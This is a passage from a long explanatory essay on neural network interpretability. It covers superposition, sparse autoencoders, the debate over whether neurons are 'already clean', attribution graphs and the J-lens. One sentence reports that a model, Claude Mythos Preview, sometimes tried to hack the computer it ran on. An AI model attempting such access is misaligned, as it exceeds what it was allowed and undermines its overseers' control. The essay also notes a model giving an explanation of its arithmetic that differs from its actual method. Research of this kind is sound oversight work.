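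Another option is to explain one decision at a time. Creel describes a program called LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a network's behaviour near a particular case. A doctor might learn from it which symptoms counted most towards a diagnosis of flu. The three-pixel edge detector shows the limits of these local explanations. For the strip (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), a local explanation gives the weights as −0.5, −0.5 and 1. For the strip (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), the output is 0 and small changes don't affect it, so the local explanation is that no pixel matters. Each explanation is correct near its own strip, but neither describes the whole neuron.

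How much these gaps matter depends on what the explanation is for. An account that covers 95% of a model's decisions may be enough to learn how it usually works, but it can't show that the model will never make a disastrous mistake, because that mistake could be in the other 5%. Amodei notes that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because a small number of errors could do great harm. The argument that networks will always be opaque is most convincing when an explanation has to rule out such errors.

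### Understanding with the help of machines

A computer may be able to use a description that is too long for a person. Lillicrap and Kording mention that future AI systems might understand networks that people can't. A modest version of this already exists. Anthropic has identified over 30 million features (properties that the network represents) in one of its models and uses an AI system to describe them, since there are too many for people to describe by hand. Amodei thought in 2025 that even a small model might contain a billion or more features.

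This would not make the network transparent in the sense defined above, because people still couldn't follow the full description. But they could ask questions about it, much as someone can use an encyclopaedia without reading all of it. The main difficulty is that the system answering the questions may be as opaque as the network it describes. People could test the system by asking it to predict the effect of changing a certain activation, then making the change. Each correct prediction would be a reason to trust it, though mainly on similar questions.

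Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years people would be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He runs a company that invests heavily in this research, and he worried that AI might advance too quickly for the research to keep up. His prediction is compatible with the argument for permanent opacity, because people could diagnose a model's problems without completely describing the model, just as a doctor can diagnose a broken arm without completely describing the patient.

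### Understanding the network and understanding the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity often matters less than people think. Scientists usually want to understand a phenomenon, such as a disease, and use a model to do so. In her view, the main limit on their understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

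Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated, even though being in the minority isn't enough by itself to make a coin move. The result is the same with coins or on a computer, and people can understand it without following each move.

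The model showed how segregation *could* arise from individual preferences, but not that it actually had, because nobody had evidence that such preferences drove people's moves. Later studies provided some limited evidence, so the model explained more about real cities than before, although the model itself had not changed.

Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted diseases, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. One of its developers, Joel Dudley, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan replies that the network still shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records. It doesn't explain why certain patients develop the disease, but she attributes this mainly to missing evidence about the disease. That seems right, within limits. Even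 if researchers could read the network perfectly and found that it relied on a certain prescription, they still wouldn't know whether the drug contributed to the illness or treated an early symptom.

The retinal photographs also support her view, since eye doctors learned of real differences between male and female eyes without anyone knowing whether the network used them.

However, opacity can cause link uncertainty. Schelling wrote the rule about neighbours into his model, so other researchers knew which preferences to ask people about. Deep Patient's developers can't test whether its patterns reflect causes of disease until they know what the patterns are. Sullivan partly agrees, saying that researchers need at least a rough idea of what a model responds to, so that they can reject one that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Even a rough idea may be hard to get if the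 network relies on a pattern that people have no concept for, as Boge fears.

Sullivan's argument also applies only when the network is a tool for studying something else. Someone who wants to know whether a language model keeps track of a story or only of word statistics is studying the network itself. She agrees that hidden details can prevent people from understanding how a model works, and in this case how the model works is the subject of study.

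## Why concepts are hard to find inside a network

To find out whether a language model keeps track of a story, researchers have to find the part of the model that does so, and the obvious parts to examine are its neurons. Examining single neurons worked well for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It seemed to fail for a neuron in a later layer that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A high activation could mean a cat or a car, and changing the activation might alter what the network does with both. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several things that look unrelated to people.

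Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. One in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. For several years, most researchers took this to mean that a network's concepts lie in combinations of neurons, and they built tools to extract those concepts. In October 2026, one of the people who had made the cat-and-car neuron famous argued that everyone had misread that neuron.

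### Five features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks small enough to understand completely.

Suppose a network must store five features in two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each feature has a direction in that plane, and neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. When a feature is active, the point moves one unit in its direction. The network reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, which measures how far the point lies in that feature's direction. If two features' directions differ by an angle θ, activating one adds cos θ to the reading of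 the other.

| Feature | Direction | First neuron | Second neuron | Reading with only "cat" active | Reading with "cat" and "key" active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Car | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Key | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Rain | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Piano | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The first neuron is positive for cats, cars and pianos and negative for keys and rain, so anyone who studied it alone would find a mix of unrelated concepts. But the network has a separate direction for each feature. When only "cat" is active, the reading along its direction is 1, and the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31. The network can remove these two false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero.

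This fails when "cat" and "key" are active together. "Car", which lies between them, reads 0.62 although there is no car, while the two true features read only 0.19. No other way of reading the activations would help, because a car at 0.62 of its usual strength produces exactly the same two activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a dog and a heart together look like an apple. Neighbouring features don't cause this problem. When "cat" and "car" are active, both read 1.31 and the rest are negative. The error therefore occurs for five of the ten possible pairs, the ones that aren't neighbours.

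The arrangement is still worthwhile if features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in about one input in 1,000, and about half of those inputs cause confusion. Reserving each neuron for one feature would avoid the confusion but leave no room for the other three features, at least one of which appears in about 3% of inputs. If each feature appeared in half of all inputs, two or more would appear together 81% of the time and the arrangement would be useless. Most text is closer to the first case, since few sentences mention a cat, a key or a piano.

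Larger networks have room for many more features. In a running list of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 in the plane. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.16. The list can therefore hold far more than 4,096 features, as long as only a small share of them are active at once.

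A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features with directions at 45 and 135 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others in which neurons look mixed even though the network does not represent more features than it has dimensions. Evidence against either polysemanticity or superposition is therefore not always evidence against the other.

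### Recovering the directions

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find them without guessing each one in advance. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is how active the dictionary's entry i is, dᵢ is that entry's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the weights eᵢ, the biases bᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constant c. Training reduces the loss

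‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active entry in proportion to its activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ gives descriptions with fewer active entries but larger errors. The directions must keep a fixed length, here 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

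The five features in a plane show why this can work. A car alone produces the activations 0.31 and 0.95. A dictionary with one entry for each neuron can reproduce them exactly, with a penalty of (0.31 + 0.95)λ = 1.26λ. A dictionary with an entry for "car" also reproduces them exactly, but its penalty is only λ. Over many inputs, the penalty tends to be lower when the entries match the features.

The autoencoder also introduces its own errors. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is lowest when fᵢ is 1 − λ/2, so every reading is slightly low. When "cat" and "key" occur together, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs "car" at 0.62, because outputting the two real features gives a loss about three times as high. The autoencoder can't correct this confusion because it is already in the activations.

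In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time one of its commercial models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also when it included a photograph of the bridge. When the researchers held this feature at a very high value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to mistakes in computer code, flattery and deception. The intervention showed that the bridge feature affected the output, which a list of matching texts could not have shown, but it didn't show that the model normally used the feature only for the bridge.

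### What goes wrong with dictionaries

Enthusiasm faded over the next year or so. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and many features proved vaguer on closer inspection. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent link to religion.

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. In a small dictionary, a single entry has to cover all dogs. A larger one can have separate entries for poodles and terriers, and an even larger one can have an entry for poodles at dog shows. Each dictionary may describe the activations fairly well, so the method can't determine how many concepts the model has.

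A larger dictionary can also capture a concept less completely than a smaller one. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "dog" and "poodle", and a poodle activates both with strength 1. Using a separate entry for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them needs an activity of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an entry for "poodle, which is a dog", and the general "dog" entry stays inactive for poodles. As a dog detector, the general entry would detect every breed except those with their own entries.

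Dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained, up to 35% of the variation in the Claude 3 Sonnet study. A similar study by OpenAI suggests that models often use the unexplained part. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which omits that part, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

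Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The resulting features can look plausible, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish them from a trained model's features. One possible reason is that the text itself has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. For example, if every occurrence of "Tuesday" enters the network as the same list of numbers, a feature that responds to "Tuesday" is little evidence of what training has added. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but researchers need to compare them with those of an untrained network to identify which ones, as they did with the probes of Othello-GPT.

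The dictionaries have also been disappointing in practice. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use them for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a property, but it doesn't depend on an autoencoder having found that property.

In 2026, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to investigate why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. The autoencoder identified active features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped restrain it. The features' labels may have been accurate, but they didn't show how the model used that information.

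### Features that curve

Sparse autoencoders represent each feature as a direction along which activations can move by different amounts, but some features have a different shape. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects studies in which language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops, and years in history as a smooth curve. Image models represent colours on surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness.

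A loop suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each step is a turn of about 51 degrees, and a model could find the day three days after Monday by turning 154 degrees. A dictionary with one entry per day can reconstruct all seven points, but it lists them as separate features among millions of others, and nothing in the list shows that they form a loop. A curve of years has no natural number of entries, so the autoencoder has to cut it into stretches, perhaps one for the 1910s and one for the 1920s. Where it cuts may depend more on the size of the dictionary than on anything in the model.

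The five directions in the plane could be five unrelated features that share the space to save room, or five points on a circle whose order means something. Moving the activations halfway between two of them would help to tell which. A point halfway between 1910 and 1920 should make a model behave as if the year were about 1915, whereas a point halfway between unrelated features such as "cat" and "car" should produce only a confused mixture.

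Researchers have started to represent a concept with a small group of directions instead of a single one. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a multidimensional rabbit feature, with the ears and the face in different places. In another example, the activations for a walking wolf change in time with its movement. Such a group preserves relations between the parts, which individual directions would hide, though Balsam is describing his own company's work.

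### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who sorted the images for the study of curve detectors and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now works at Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the field had turned to dictionaries because of a mistake. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He began by looking again at pictures he had already seen hundreds of times, the ones that most strongly activated the cat-and-car neuron. He spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common and saw that it was a V shape, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car can form a similar outline. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's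 face or a snail's shell. Round shapes lower its activation.

The response to the pool table is the best evidence that the neuron detects a V shape, since there would be no reason to expect that response from a detector of cats and cars. But the neuron may not be *only* a V detector. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that a revision of the essay on 30 October made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the underlying feature they share. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain Vs and pictures of cats with altered outlines would show how much of its activation depends on the shape. The curve detectors passed tests of this kind.

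Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons could recover the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no published circuit in which a feature is spread out and then recovered this way. This is a serious objection, because storing a feature in overlapping directions is useless if no later part of the network reads it.

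His experiments with InceptionV1 provide broader evidence. When he and his colleagues first studied it, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained the network with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as all cars, which the larger versions divided into specific kinds. If a lack of room forces networks to combine unrelated things, the small versions should instead have had the most jumbled neurons.

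### How a neuron acquires more than one meaning

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one pattern also starts responding to a related one, and from there to another. In his example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, even though it developed through small steps between related patterns.

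Other neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things until a researcher examines them differently. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing encoded text. Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, and found "pr" words in both. Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and also seemed to respond to unrelated things. Often it was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the analysis tool missed because it considered only the preceding text.

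Responses that look unrelated can make sense under the right category, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello. But someone who looks hard enough can find a connection between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. The neuron might detect Italian products, or the shared origin might be a coincidence that someone noticed afterwards. To find out, a researcher would have to use the description to predict how the neuron responds to other Italian products and to similar products from elsewhere.

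How a neuron developed doesn't settle what it means now. Through recursive generalisation, a neuron can come to respond to something far from what it first responded to, even if each step was small and reasonable. If a later layer treats "iy" and "do it yourself" in the same way, that may still be a problem for the network. But a neuron that gained its meanings this way is easier to study than one whose meanings were packed together arbitrarily, because each meaning gives some clue to the others.

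### From under 2% to 90%

The essay's most widely quoted result comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. The three-pixel edge detector can't output a negative number, but the neurons of many current language models can. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a function called SiLU:

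activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive, so it acts roughly as a gate, and u mostly determines the sign of the neuron's activation. The neuron adds a certain list of numbers to the running list when its activation is positive and subtracts the same list when its activation is negative.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that was positive for ships and negative for tax law would count as two clean poles, each with one job. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would be clean in 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons would still have two unrelated jobs. Counting poles is reasonable if the model uses the two signs for different purposes, but earlier studies used a different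 unit.

Those studies gave much lower figures. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. It used GPT-4 to describe each neuron, then tested how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from that description.

| Study | Model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with an adequate description | 1.7% |
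| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore combines a newer model, better tools, a different unit of analysis and an easier criterion. Mowshowitz makes the same objection on thezvi, although he considers the essay good work. The new result for GPT-2 XL, reported by Hindustan Times, is the nearest to a fair comparison. With a random sample of 500, chance would shift a 70% result by only about four percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the entire increase to 70% must come from the tools and the criterion. The old figure was therefore a poor measure of how disorderly the network was, but the easier criterion may account for some of the improvement.

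Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are examined and on what counts as one thing. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He once removed the overall score but put it back because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

### How other researchers responded

Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay than some people outside the field, who greeted it as a historic discovery. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and found the "mine" and "yours" code in Othello-GPT, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and still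 finds several of its examples polysemantic.

His other objection is that even if every label were correct, people might not be able to guarantee that they understood everything a neuron does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could form part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a representation of socks. A list of neurons and their meanings wouldn't reveal this danger, because it comes from the combination.

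Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of sparse autoencoders in GPT-4, seems to have had a similarly muted reaction, though the evidence is second-hand. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Evžen Wybitul says that OpenAI employees from other fields were excited about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was "fine".

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

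Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily contradict each other. Knowing that a neuron responds to V shapes explains only a small part of why a network calls a picture a cat. A researcher also needs to know what makes the neuron active, which later neurons use its output and what they do with it. Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as nouns than as gates that let some information through and hold back the rest, so his account also requires more than a label for each neuron. The two percentages can't be compared exactly because neither comes with a measure of understanding that would allow it.

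### Evidence from language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Cammarata, earlier the same year. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. This removes one reason to prefer a dictionary of features, since a description in terms of neurons needn't be longer and doesn't depend on a second network.

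Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, although a small average increase can hide large errors on rare inputs.

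Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model activate a neuron and which later parts use it. They grouped these patterns into "modes", each a role the neuron plays. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers also say that some neurons are polysemantic. Their results support the general claim in Cammarata's essay but don't reproduce the 90% figure, because the model and the way of counting were different.

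The paper's tests of prediction are its best part, because they guard against descriptions that only sound right. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. A model given only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague label such as "ships" would exclude most random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have undone. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

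In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's running list as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs had missed this.

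In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact isn't stored in one place. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons without being mixed with unrelated concepts.

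### Many neurons at once

Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a single prediction may depend on more of them than a person can follow. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai researchers measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

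They also questioned the figure of 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the required share down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. The researchers haven't checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire studied, and they haven't yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

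Clean neurons would not remove superposition everywhere, either. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and each neuron adds to or subtracts from running lists of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in such a list can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap, even within one layer. Researchers may still need something like a dictionary to read the running list between layers or to understand attention. Balsam expects them to need different tools for neurons, attention and the running list.

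It is useful to judge neurons by the same practical tests that sparse autoencoders did badly on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A trained classifier is of little use for that task because the auditor doesn't yet know what to label.

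## Why a network's reasoning is hard to follow

Even if researchers had a correct label for every neuron in a language model, they couldn't tell from the labels alone how the model reached an answer. When the model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", they could list the active concepts, probably including Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital", in which case the neurons for Texas could be active without affecting the answer.

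Researchers can test whether a network's answer depends on an intermediate step by changing that step. If the network answers "Austin" by first identifying Texas, replacing its internal representation of Texas with the one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". But researchers have to think of testing for Texas first. Thousands of features may be active at once, and because every layer adds to the same running list of numbers, each feature can affect any later layer. Testing every pair would take far too long, so researchers need a way to find the few connections that matter.

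### Drawing the connections

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes a method for finding circuits in a model. The researchers train a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward parts, then replace those parts with it.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single list of activations. A transcoder is similar, but it reproduces a feed-forward part's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found at one layer can contribute to the output of every later feed-forward part, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten.

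For a particular prompt, the researchers also record where attention moved information in the original model, and hold that fixed. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

Suppose a feature that makes the model output "Austin" receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.7 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.4 from "Dallas". The total is 2.3, about half of it from "Texas". A program calculates these contributions for all the active features and draws an attribution graph, in which arrows lead from the words of the prompt through the features to the possible next tokens. The graphs made by *circuit-tracer*, a public software package, also contain error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

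In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. For the question about Dallas, they found that the model used two paths at once, one through Texas and one directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### A rhyme chosen before the line

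A language model writes one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for a line before it starts writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model added a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model didn't improvise the second line and pick a rhyme only at the end.

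When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. These changes had an effect only at the line break.

"Rabbit" was therefore probably not active merely because the first line mentioned a carrot, since that association wouldn't explain why the model wrote a different line to suit a different ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits similar to Haiku's. So a model trained to predict the next token can plan several words ahead, and a reader of the finished poem can't tell when it chose the rhyme.

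### How a model adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out only its last digit. Together they give the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between, say, 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95.

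When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. This is a correct way to add the numbers, but the researchers found no sign of it in the graph. Nothing in the model's training required its explanation to match its method. It probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and to do addition by predicting the answers to sums.

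The graph doesn't capture everything the model does, so it may have missed a carrying step. But the simplest reading is that the model gave a plausible description of how someone might add, and produced it separately from the addition. There is no evidence that the model could have given a more accurate explanation, so calling this one a lie would go too far.

### What the replacement leaves out

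Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph captured only part of the computation, and a person could need hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Much of what is missing concerns attention. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention selected that information rather than something else. In a story with two keys, the hardest step may be finding the one the question is about, and the graph would not explain how the model did it.

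Graphs are also hard to read when a feature prevents an output. Suppose a model is about to name a person, but a feature for unfamiliar names suppresses that answer. The graph contains only active features, so it omits both the suppressed answer and the arrow that would explain the suppression. Error nodes leave a different gap, because an arrow from one shows that something affected the answer but not what it was.

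The replacement might also reach the right output by steps that the original model doesn't take, because a transcoder learns to match outputs. An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses. Interventions on the original model, such as the changed rhyme, provide stronger evidence.

### Finding states that a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it did so, instead of trying to trace every step of its reasoning. They then tested whether the model reasons with those states.

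Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a slight change in the model's state at one layer would change its state after the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. For each layer, the researchers averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the running list of numbers at the chosen layer, and h_final is the list after the last layer. J is a table with an entry for every pair of numbers in the two lists, which gives the average change in the second number when the first rises slightly. The model's own last step, W, turns a final list into a score for every token. Combining the two gives a score for every token from a state in the middle of the model:

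scores = W · norm(J h)

The function "norm" rescales the list. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the state makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction at each layer, and moving the state in that direction makes the word more likely on average.

The lens has to average over many texts to pick out general connections and mostly ignore accidental ones. Suppose one of 1,000 texts includes an instruction to answer "spider" if a sum is even. In that text, the model's state for "even" might raise the score of "spider" by 2, but it would have no effect in the other 999, so the average is 0.002. If a state that stands for spiders raises the score by 0.2 in every text, the average is 0.2.

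Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean all the states that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it gives the next token. In the layers between, it often gives words that appear in neither the input nor the output. For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

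### Turning a spider into an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the J-space at the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. They measured how far the model's internal state extended in the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

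On 50 questions with an unspoken step like this one, replacing the unspoken concept with a random alternative produced the alternative's answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the concept swaps worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

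If a model has one general-purpose state for a country, changing that state should affect every question about the country. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China inside a model, then asked for the capital, language and continent. The model gave China's each time. They repeated the test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

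The J-space contains only a small part of what a model represents about a concept. The researchers split each concept's activation pattern into the parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped each part separately.

| Task | Share of the pattern inside the J-space | Success when swapping the inside part | Success when swapping the outside part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
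| Answer a question with an unspoken step | roughly 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The naming task counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, while the questions required the new answer to come first. The 28% success rate from changing the part outside the J-space fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the J-space part from changing in response, so most of that effect also went through the J-space. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it shows that a small part of the pattern has most of the influence on these tasks. The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

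### What a model loses without its J-space

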